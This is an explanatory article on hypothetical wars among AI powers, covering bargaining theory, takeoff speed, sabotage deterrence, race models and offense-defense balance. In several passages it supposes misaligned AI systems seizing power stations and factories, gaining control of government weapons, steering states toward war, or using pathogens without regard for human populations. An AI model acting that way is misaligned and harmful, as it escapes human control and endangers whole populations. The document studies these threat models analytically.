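# War Between Advanced AI Systems, or Between Powers Armed With Them

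## What a war among AI powers would be

A war among AI powers is an armed conflict between actors that each command advanced artificial intelligence, none of them strong enough to dictate to the rest. An *AI power* may be a state, a company, a faction inside a country, or an AI system acting for itself. Such a war would take place in a *multipolar* world, where several actors hold independent power and may use much of it to fight over resources, territory or the long-term future. Many writers on the dangers of AI instead picture a *unipolar* world, where one government or one machine gets so far ahead that resistance is hopeless.

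No war among AI powers has happened, and some of the technology it would involve does not yet exist. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and *superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. How likely and how destructive a war would be depends heavily on how quickly AI advances from AGI to superintelligence, whether attack or defense is easier, and how many powers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

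### Who would fight

The most familiar case is a war between states. American analysts might conclude, for example, that a Chinese laboratory is months away from AGI. The president could wait, negotiate, sabotage the laboratory's computers or bomb them, and Beijing might answer sabotage or bombing with force. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that officials rehearse this decision in an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the reverse case, in which the United States develops AGI first and its adversaries expect it to use the advantage to threaten their survival. They write that a government that believed this might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

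Companies and domestic factions could also fight. A defense minister might secretly arrange for the army's drones, and the AI that directs them, to obey him alone, then move against a parliament whose guards rely on a different company's AI. Such civil wars get less attention than war between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines whether they deserve more, since a small war might draw in large states or worsen the harm from AI systems that escape human control. Rival states may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest recount that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An attack that a company regards as commercial sabotage could therefore look like an act of state to a foreign government.

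In a third case, no human gives the orders. A *misaligned AI* is a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Suppose two of them, built by different companies, have gained control of power stations, chip factories and robot workshops on separate continents. Each needs land and electricity that the other holds, and one sends drones into the other's territory. The people in the two territories did not choose the war, and they affect the fighting only by helping or getting in the way.

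A war could also be a mixture of the two, with AI systems acting through states. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a misaligned AI offers its services to governments that fear American dominance and gains some control over their weapons. It ends up bargaining with a rival AI over shares of outer space. To outsiders, such a conflict would look like an ordinary dispute between governments.

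The difference between these cases matters because it determines who decides to fight and who bears the losses. A government that starts a war puts its own cities at risk. An AI with copies running in a dozen countries might lose very little if one of those countries were devastated, so a threat that would restrain that country's leaders might not restrain the AI advising them.

### What they would fight over

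Computing power would be a prime target, since AI runs on it. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) lists among AI's scarce inputs the most advanced chip factories, the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, electricity, and elite engineers and data scientists who number only in the hundreds. An enemy could locate nearly all of these. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and the outages disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). By October, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reported attacks in Russia and Ukraine. These were conventional wars with other causes, so they show only that armies now consider data centers worth hitting.

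A missile strike on a data center, however, takes computing power away from the enemy without giving it to the attacker, which makes sense mainly when the attacker is concerned about the next generation of AI. Such an attacker wants control over what gets built next, and strikes existing machines because they are within reach. The same concern drives the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on computing and energy sites, to prevent it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines this argument claim by claim.

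Territory would still matter in a war among AI powers, and some of it would matter for new reasons. Taiwan was a flashpoint before AI became a concern, and its factories now make most of the world's most advanced chips. Space is the most distant prize and could be the largest, because nearly all the energy and matter a civilization could use lies beyond the Earth. How much a belligerent values space depends on its goals. A government facing an election may place almost no value on distant galaxies, while an AI with goals that span billions of years may care about little else.

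### Speed, lead and advantage

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. *Lag* is the time by which a follower trails the leader. Anthropic, the American AI developer, has argued that with the right policies the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Lags are shorter among the leading American companies, several of which are now close together.

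How much it matters that one power lags behind another depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts twenty years, a power that trails by eighteen months has somewhat worse systems than its rival and can probably still defend itself. If takeoff lasts three months, the same power may still be working toward human-level AI while its rival already has superintelligence.

A power has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead is large enough for it to defeat or disarm every rival with losses it can accept. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, which also requires the leader to get its way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, chiefly because of nuclear weapons. A state with a *second strike* capability can retaliate after a first attack, so a would-be hegemon has to reduce that retaliation to a level it can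 bear.

The political scientist James Fearon notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even though it has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. He doesn't expect AI to undo that protection, which would take either a strike that destroys all of an enemy's warheads at once or a nearly perfect defense against them. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and nobody can test it in advance. The enemy can also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons where missile defenses do not reach.

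This argument is a strong account of what AI could do to a well-prepared nuclear state, but a much weaker reason to expect stability. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government convinced that its deterrent will fail next year has a motive to strike this year, even if technical experts disagree.

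The *offense-defense balance* is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of stopping it. If a swarm of drones costs $1 million and a city needs $10 million of interceptors to stop it, the balance favors offense. A balance that favors offense does not by itself cause war. Nuclear missiles are very hard to stop, but the certainty of retaliation has so far kept nuclear-armed states from launching them at each other.

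By these distinctions, a world is not multipolar merely because several laboratories have similar models. CNAS divides the American-Chinese rivalry into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it alone, and both have it. Even when only one state has AGI, the world may stay multipolar, because that state must still turn its AI into wealth, weapons and influence, and its rival still has an army and perhaps a nuclear arsenal.

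### Why fighting is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides want. The two sides could instead agree beforehand to the division that the fighting would produce, and keep what it would destroy. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore asked what stops rational leaders from finding a bargain that both would prefer to war. The prospect of gaining something by force does not by itself explain why they fight, because each side could gain more from the right settlement.

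*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a version of the problem simple enough to work by hand. Two powers, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and A takes the rest with probability *p*; otherwise B takes it. On average, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B.

Suppose A's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.6 and the fraction of the prize that war would destroy, *d*, is 0.2. A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. B therefore prefers any settlement that gives A less than 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, and both sides prefer peace if A's share is between 0.48 and 0.68. The width of this *bargaining range*, 0.20, equals the fraction that war would destroy. If the prize is a hundred data centers, a split of 58 to 42 gives each side ten more than it could expect, on average,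 from a war.

Changing the odds shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of victory rises to 0.9, its share in those settlements runs from 0.72 to 0.92, so A gets better terms and still has no reason to fight for them. A grievance doesn't have to end in war either. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning but holds only 0.30 of the prize today, it would rather fight than accept this. B, knowing this, would rather hand over another 0.18 and keep 0.52 than fight for an expected 0.32.

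On the usual account, bargaining still fails for three reasons: the sides have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to bluff, they cannot commit to keeping their promises, or what they are disputing cannot be divided.

Private information can eliminate the range. Suppose A and B each believe, based on what only they know, that they would win with probability 0.8. Each then expects 0.64 from war, and no division of a single prize gives both sides 0.64. They can't solve the problem just by telling each other what they know, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. AI may make this worse, since laboratories keep their best models secret and may have reasons to make them look stronger or weaker than they are.

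Promises are hard to rely on over time. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides have all the relevant information, because the side about to become stronger cannot guarantee that it will still honor the agreed terms once it is. Patell and Guest add that governments change their personnel and aims, so an adversary may believe a president's assurances but still worry about the successor who inherits the weapons.

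Indivisible prizes are the least convincing of the three explanations. Fearon points out that rivals can usually trade one issue against another, pay each other, take turns or draw lots, and that when they don't, the obstacle tends to be domestic politics. Powell goes further and treats the whole category as a problem of trusting promises. Two claimants to one throne could toss a coin instead of fighting, if the loser would accept the result. The lead in AI looks indivisible because two powers cannot both be first, but they could share the proceeds or build the system together if each trusted the other to keep the agreement.

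This reasoning treats each side as a single decision-maker that suffers the losses from its own wars. Fearon acknowledges that leaders sometimes collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, but sets this aside to keep the theory simple. It can't be set aside for AI systems acting through states. An AI that steers a government toward war may count none of the government's losses as its own, so a settlement that suits the host country may be worthless to the AI. Attacks on data centers raise a similar difficulty. A power that wants its rival's machines gone does not regard their destruction as waste, so it has less to lose by fighting than a simple count of the damage suggests, although an agreed and inspected shutdown would serve the same purpose without an attack.

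### What could count as evidence

Since nobody has observed a war among AI powers, all the evidence about one is indirect. Formal models like Powell's show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether those assumptions will fit future AI powers. Physical calculations can limit how fast a fleet could cross between stars, but can't show whether anyone would want to send one. Past wars provide a long record of decisions that led to real deaths, but humans made those decisions. Observations of present systems and conflicts, such as the strikes on data centers, are current, but today's AI is far weaker than the AI the theories concern. Experiments can change one condition at a time. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and in the basic version the wars that broke out started almost immediately. The models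 risked no real losses, however, and a different model or a reworded prompt might behave differently. Tabletop exercises are structured games in which people make decisions in an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND series in which players work through an AI emergency with a simulated National Security Advisor. Such exercises can reveal options and confusions that planners had missed, but they are poor at estimating probabilities because the players are few and know that nobody will die. Written scenarios can test whether a chain of events is coherent, but adding detail doesn't make the events more likely. Forecasts attach numbers to expectations, but forecasters have no track record on an event without precedent.

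## Takeoff speed, the number of rivals and the incentive to strike first

Many writers expect a fast takeoff to leave one dominant power and a slow one to leave several. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project that built a superintelligent machine a few months before anyone else could use those months to stop its competitors. Bostrom thought a leader might manage this "even if the takeoff is not fast", because progress should speed up once the AI makes most of the improvements to itself. Delaney adds that a small initial lead could widen in this way until the leader could interfere with its rivals' AI projects.

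If two powers follow the same path of improvement six months apart, and capability doubles every year, the leader is half a doubling ahead, so it is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same six months contain six doublings, and the leader is 2^6, or 64, times as capable. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes a fast takeoff in which the doubling time itself shrinks from a year to a month, then a week, then a day. With weekly doublings, a lead of just one month would make the leader about 20 times as capable.

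Capability has no natural unit, however, and a factor of 64 does not translate directly into battles won. The leader's starting size also matters. In Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. A superpower, with its existing army and large economy, would need a much smaller multiple than a company. Christiano agreed that very fast change would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

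### What a lead is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the 20- or 30-year lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks in that war, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive after a very rapid takeoff.

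But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's advanced weapons were already in service when the war began. A power that leads in AI would still have to design such weapons, build them and train people or machines to use them. CNAS therefore objects that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks that its AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and later political effects. Loss of control and political upheaval could leave the leading state weaker.

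This objection is strongest for AI at roughly human level, which is what CNAS means by AGI. Aschenbrenner has in mind something much more capable, including robot factories that would speed up production as well as design. Slow conversion also delays both sides. If each needs two years to turn a breakthrough into a weapon, a follower six months behind still gets the weapon six months after the leader. The follower does gain warning, and two years in which to spy, copy or prepare a different defense. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

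### Slow takeoff with a single winner

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one power might gain a decisive advantage over the others even if takeoff were gradual. He started from Christiano's expectation that takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era. He gave the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, about a 90 percent chance against everyone else combined. The equivalent lead would be three years if change were 10 times faster, and less than four months if it were 100 times faster.

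Technology projects often have leads that long. They may also keep those leads, since a company can guard its secrets better than a whole economy can. Britain, for example, tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

A few months later, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the original argument was wrong because it rested on confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows. The leader is three years ahead. If the whole field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

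The leader keeps more of its lead when projects keep their discoveries secret. Kokotajlo compares the leader and the follower to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This represents the case where every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from discoveries open to everyone, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

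The same correction applies to the factor of 64, which assumes that the follower is still six months behind when capability doubles monthly. If the six-month lag instead arose while capability doubled yearly, and both powers share every later advance, the leader's capability stays at 1.4 times the follower's, and the lag shrinks to about two weeks once doubling becomes monthly. A fast takeoff therefore favors a single winner only if the leader can keep much of its progress private. But a company that refuses to sell its best technology gives up revenue that its competitors can earn and reinvest.

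Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. It might then gain control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. Christiano, who disagreed with him mainly about companies, accepted that a major state could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

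### A race between attack and defense

A lead is useful in war if it lets the leader strike before the follower can resist. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein built the *Lag-Attack-Defense model* around this idea, with power-seeking AI systems as the fighters. The leader begins its takeoff first, and the follower begins after the lag. Each then needs the same takeoff time before it can start planning an attack or a defense. The leader can strike after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, plus takeoff time, plus defense time. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels, so one power prevails if:

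attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defense takes 20, and the follower finishes its takeoff 15 days after the leader. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the leader strikes on day 30 and wins, because the follower would not be safe until day 35. If the lag is only 5 days, the follower is safe on day 25, the attack fails, and the world still has two powers. With these attack and defense times, the outcome changes at a lag of 10 days.

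Takeoff time drops out only if both sides take equally long. In that case, surprisingly, a takeoff of one week and a takeoff of ten years could end in the same way. If their speeds differ, a longer takeoff gives the difference more time to add up. Suppose the leader's takeoff lasts 100 days and the follower, by copying, finishes its own in 90. With a lag of 15 days, the follower is now safe on day 25 instead of day 35, and survives. If the leader's takeoff lasted only 10 days, the same 10 percent saving would gain the follower only one day, and the leader would still win.

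Speed also affects the three remaining terms. Suppose faster AI cuts attack time from 30 days to 3 and defense time from 20 days to 2, while the lag stays at 5 days. The follower, which survived at the old speed, now loses, because the attack takes 3 days and the lag and defense together take 7. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to half a day, the follower survives again. Acceleration therefore helps the leader when the lag shrinks more slowly than the time needed to attack and defend, so the outcome again depends on Kokotajlo's question of how much progress the two sides share.

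The model simplifies war a great deal. An attack either disables its target for good or fails, a finished defense stops every later attack, and nobody bargains. These assumptions suit cyberattacks, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had in mind, better than they suit armies. Still, the model shows how a destructive war could start by mistake. A leader that believes the lag is 15 days when it is really 5 will attack on day 30, but its enemy will have been ready since day 25.

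In a fuller version of the model, the leader also considers what it could lose. If victory is worth 1 to it, peaceful coexistence 0.6 and a failed attack 0, it attacks when its chance of success is above 60 percent. If the victim can barely retaliate, so that a failed attack is still worth 0.5, a chance above 20 percent is enough. Doubt about who is ahead makes attacks less likely, since a power that might be the follower has more reason to spend its time on defense. The model leaves out bargaining, so it captures how uncertainty discourages attacks but not how hidden information can make negotiations fail.

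### Fighting before it is too late

The follower has its own reason to start a war, because its position may soon be much worse. In the earlier example of powers A and B, where war would destroy a fifth of the prize, B can expect 0.32 from fighting today. Suppose the prize arrives in ten equal yearly shares, and A is one year away from an AI that would raise its chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.95. After that year, war would be worth only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of the remaining prize to B, and A would not have to offer it more. Even if A gives B the whole first year's share, B gets only 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.9, or about 0.14, by waiting, so it does better to fight now. A could promise B a larger share later, but nothing would force A to keep the promise.

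A slower shift makes peace possible. If B's chance of winning falls by 3.5 percentage points a year, A can make waiting worth as much as 0.36 to B, which is more than the 0.32 B expects from war. A takeoff of a few weeks might be over before B noticed, so the most dangerous speed is probably in between, slow enough for B to see the shift coming but too fast for A to compensate B for it. Kreps and colleagues debate a similar question, whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid race.

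The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt applies this reasoning to nuclear war. States now keep many of their commitments because others can punish them later, and a state that got far enough ahead would no longer have to fear punishment. A rival that foresaw this might decide that war was its best option while it could still fight. New technology could also make leaders misjudge their position and miss a settlement that everyone would prefer. A state with a secret weapon would struggle to use it to win better terms, because even a small demonstration would help its enemies learn from it and respond.

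Cotton-Barratt does not estimate how likely such a war is, but notes that not knowing whether the risk will rise or fall is no reason to worry less, because a large rise would add more risk than a large fall would remove. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1 percent, a tenfold fall would remove 0.9 percentage points and a tenfold rise would add 9. Cotton-Barratt mainly proposes that states agree early about how to share the power that AI brings as well as the wealth, since many governments value control for its own sake. AI could eventually help them negotiate and keep such agreements, but Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to grow before the tools are good enough to trust.

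### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear to create stability. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, each great power would be ready to sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. It might start by covertly degrading the training runs that produce the rival's new models, and go as far as physical attacks on data centers. States that expected such sabotage would not try for a monopoly. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might respond to an American project in the same way.

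In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a follower that waits until it has comparable AI can win only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defense time. With a lag of 5 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defense time of 20 days, it cannot win, because it needs 35 days. This suggests that the saboteur would have to strike early, with existing weapons, before the leader's takeoff was complete and therefore before anyone could be sure what the project would achieve.

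Three RAND analysts think this would make the threat both weak and dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) set out their objections to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would have reliable intelligence on the other's progress or an obvious threshold for attacking, and a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably prevent the attack. Each would watch the other for a warning sign that neither could define, a situation the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

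The point about targets counts most against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. A single well-placed intruder might be enough to ruin one training run, and a state might do this without admitting it. But that would only delay the victim, which would move its next attempt somewhere better protected. The lack of a threshold is a harder objection to answer, because a state that relies on sabotage has to act first, based on a forecast, while a state with a nuclear second strike can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened.

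Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI, and disperse and harden their computing. The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed such a moment was coming might still be tempted to strike. A sudden jump in capability would undermine the plan when it was most needed.

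*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that depends less on how AGI arrives. It recommends that the United States make sure it can survive any outcome of the race, rather than stake everything on winning or try to slow the race down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this shortens defense time and makes an attack less likely to succeed. Unlike sabotage, the strategy does not require the United States to know exactly how far China has progressed. But the counters must be ready before the weapons they are meant to stop, which would be difficult if takeoff lasts only months.

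### Two-player models of the race

Several researchers have modeled the transition as a game between two states, often starting from the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A state loses 1 by building them, and the state that gets them first takes 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each state does better by 1 if it builds, whatever the other does, so both build. Using the weapons is a different game, because a state that faces retaliation does best to hold back as long as its enemy does. A model of the decision to build AGI may therefore reveal little about the decision to go to war.

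Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each country does best to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition does not help, even though players who will meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, or AI that escapes control.

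*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that a shared danger may not restrain anyone. In its model, two players choose when to deploy AGI, and preemption means deploying first, not attacking. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the AGI is safe with probability 0.5. If it is unsafe, both players lose 200. A player that deploys first can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60. A player that lets its rival go first faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, and can expect −100. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

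The size of the disaster does not affect this choice, because it appears in both sums and cancels out. In the example, going first beats going second whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the possible loss doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 420 while the lower stays at 20, so a worse disaster widens the range in which both players race against their own interests.

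A player has more reason to get there first if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, going second is worth −120 to it instead of −100. If both players think this way, a greater possible disaster gives each of them more reason to race.

This reasoning assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would get 0, which is much better than −60. An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) covers the choice before the race begins and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because whether shared danger restrains the players depends on whether each believes the other can still be stopped or persuaded.

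Tan's players also cannot attack each other, and adding that option makes war more attractive. In the example, a state that halted its rival's project by force and then did not deploy its own would come out ahead as long as the attack and any retaliation reduced its payoff by less than 60. If AGI is very dangerous, a state could thus have a reason to fight even if it did not want to dominate anyone.

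One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the loser were sure of about 48 percent of it, neither player would deploy until the expected gain covered the expected losses of both. Inspections would also help while both sides were far from AGI, because each could see that it had time to work on safety. But once inspections showed that one side was close, the other might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore suggests combining inspections with a shared prize, but the loser would have to trust the winner to hand over the promised share after becoming strong enough to refuse.

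## Models of attack and defence as military technology matures

The Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes that the time a power needs to prepare an attack or a defense is fixed. In practice, both times depend on how much each side invests, and AI could greatly increase that investment by designing weapons, running factories and searching software for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both sides invest more.

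These models start from a *contest success function*, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success based on how much each side invests. Success can mean the chance of victory or a share of the prize, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. Hirshleifer distinguishes formulas that depend on the ratio of the two investments from formulas that depend on the difference. Under a ratio formula, 200 tanks have the same chance against 100 as 2,000 have against 1,000. Some definitions of the offense-defense balance implicitly assume the same scaling, so that an attacker that needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses must need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

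Garfinkel and Dafoe drop the assumption and ask how the balance *scales*, meaning how it changes as both sides invest more. A conflict scales in favor of offense if an attacker that always matches the defender's spending does better at higher levels of spending, and in favor of defense if the attacker does worse. In their models of ground invasion and cyberattack, rising investment helps the attacker up to a point and the defender after that.

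### Gaps in a front line

A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go around it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

The invasion model works in a similar way. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for at most 100 tanks from either side, and the attacker loses two tanks for every defending tank it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its tanks evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has 100 tanks, the defender puts 10 at each crossing. The attacker sends all 100 to one crossing, loses 20, and gets 80 through. If each side has 300, the attacker fills three crossings, loses 60 tanks at each, and gets 120 through. But if each side has 500, the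 defender has 50 tanks at every crossing, enough to destroy all 100 that the attacker can fit there, so none get through.

The model assumes that all crossings are alike and that no reinforcements arrive during the battle. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more realistic versions showed the same basic pattern. Surprise matters more than these simplifications. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used false information to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. If AI surveillance had shown the defender in the example where the attack was coming, even 100 tanks would have been enough to stop it.

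### Flaws in software

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that an attacker knows about but the defender does not. In the cyberattack model, each side searches the same software, and the defender patches whatever it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side finds one flaw per unit of effort, on average, until none are left. The pattern is the same if flaws become harder to find as the search goes on.

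Suppose an attacker and a defender independently search a system that has 100 flaws, and a side that makes effort *x* finds a share of them equal to 1 − e^(−x). The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If both make effort *x*, there are on average 100 × (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x) such flaws.

| Effort by each side | Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the owner installs every patch | Usable flaws if the owner installs none |
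|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 95 |

At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly all of the flaws it finds. At an effort of 0.69 each side finds half the flaws, and the defender has patched half of what the attacker found. At an effort of 3 the defender has patched almost everything.

Five flaws may still be enough for an attacker, since the American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four zero-days in Windows. In the model's example, the average number of usable flaws does not fall below 0.1 until both sides reach an effort of about 7, ten times the level at which attackers do best. A defender could therefore remain unsafe long after passing the worst point.

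The result also depends on both sides increasing their effort together. If the attacker raises its effort from 0.69 to 3 while the defender stays at 0.69, the number of usable flaws rises from 25 to 48. The result also assumes a finite supply of flaws. If programmers use AI to write twice as much code of the same quality, there are twice as many flaws to find, and patches can introduce new ones. The defender gains only if its searches outpace the new code. It could benefit sooner if both sides use similar AI tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws and the defender will patch more of those the attacker knows.

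The last column of the table shows that when patches do not reach the machine, more searching helps the attacker at every level. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organizations with old software and few security staff are in this position. They cite a British government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many such firms have escaped attack because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets, and AI removes that protection by reducing the skilled work each attack requires. In a war, a power could have well-defended military networks while its water companies and hospitals remained easy targets.

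### Missiles, drones and pathogens

In both models, a full defense at any one point stops an attack there, and a defender that invests enough can fully cover every point. A defender that invests less leaves gaps that the attacker can use. Whether other kinds of conflict follow the same pattern depends mostly on whether complete coverage is possible.

In missile defense, growth on both sides probably keeps helping the attacker. Suppose an interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, and a warship fires two at every incoming missile. Each missile then gets through with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. On average, 0.9 missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 9 get through in an attack of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors against the larger attack. To reverse this trend, the defender would need a barrier of interceptors so dense that nothing could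 pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is feasible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

Drones might be different, because a defending swarm can hover around a target, coordinate its movements and attack several intruders in turn, and so might be able to cover every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and expect larger swarms to help attackers at first. Even if a swarm could protect one air base completely, a country has thousands of places worth attacking, and a defender that must guard them all is in the same position as the one with ten tanks at each crossing.

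Their article leaves pathogens for later work, but the same reasoning suggests that biology would be among the hardest areas to defend. Every unprotected person is a gap in the defence, and a vaccine, like a software patch, works only where it arrives in time. A contagious pathogen multiplies after release, so a single gap may be enough. Filtered air, constant monitoring and very fast vaccine production could eventually close most of the gaps. States have a reason not to use such weapons, since a disease can spread back to their own people, but an AI power that did not depend on a human population would not have that reason.

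Current evidence about AI and biological weapons mostly concerns novices. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Large states already employ experts, so this finding is weak evidence about what AI would add to a war between them.

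### Why an even balance may be the worst

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that the welfare of states follows a U shape as attack becomes easier. Welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, lowest when neither attack nor defense has much of one, and higher again when attack has a large advantage.

The model has two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. If the attacker has arms *a* and the defender has arms *d*, the attacker wins with probability *ma* / (*ma* + *d*), where *m* is the advantage of attacking. When *m* is 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning, and when *m* is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's.

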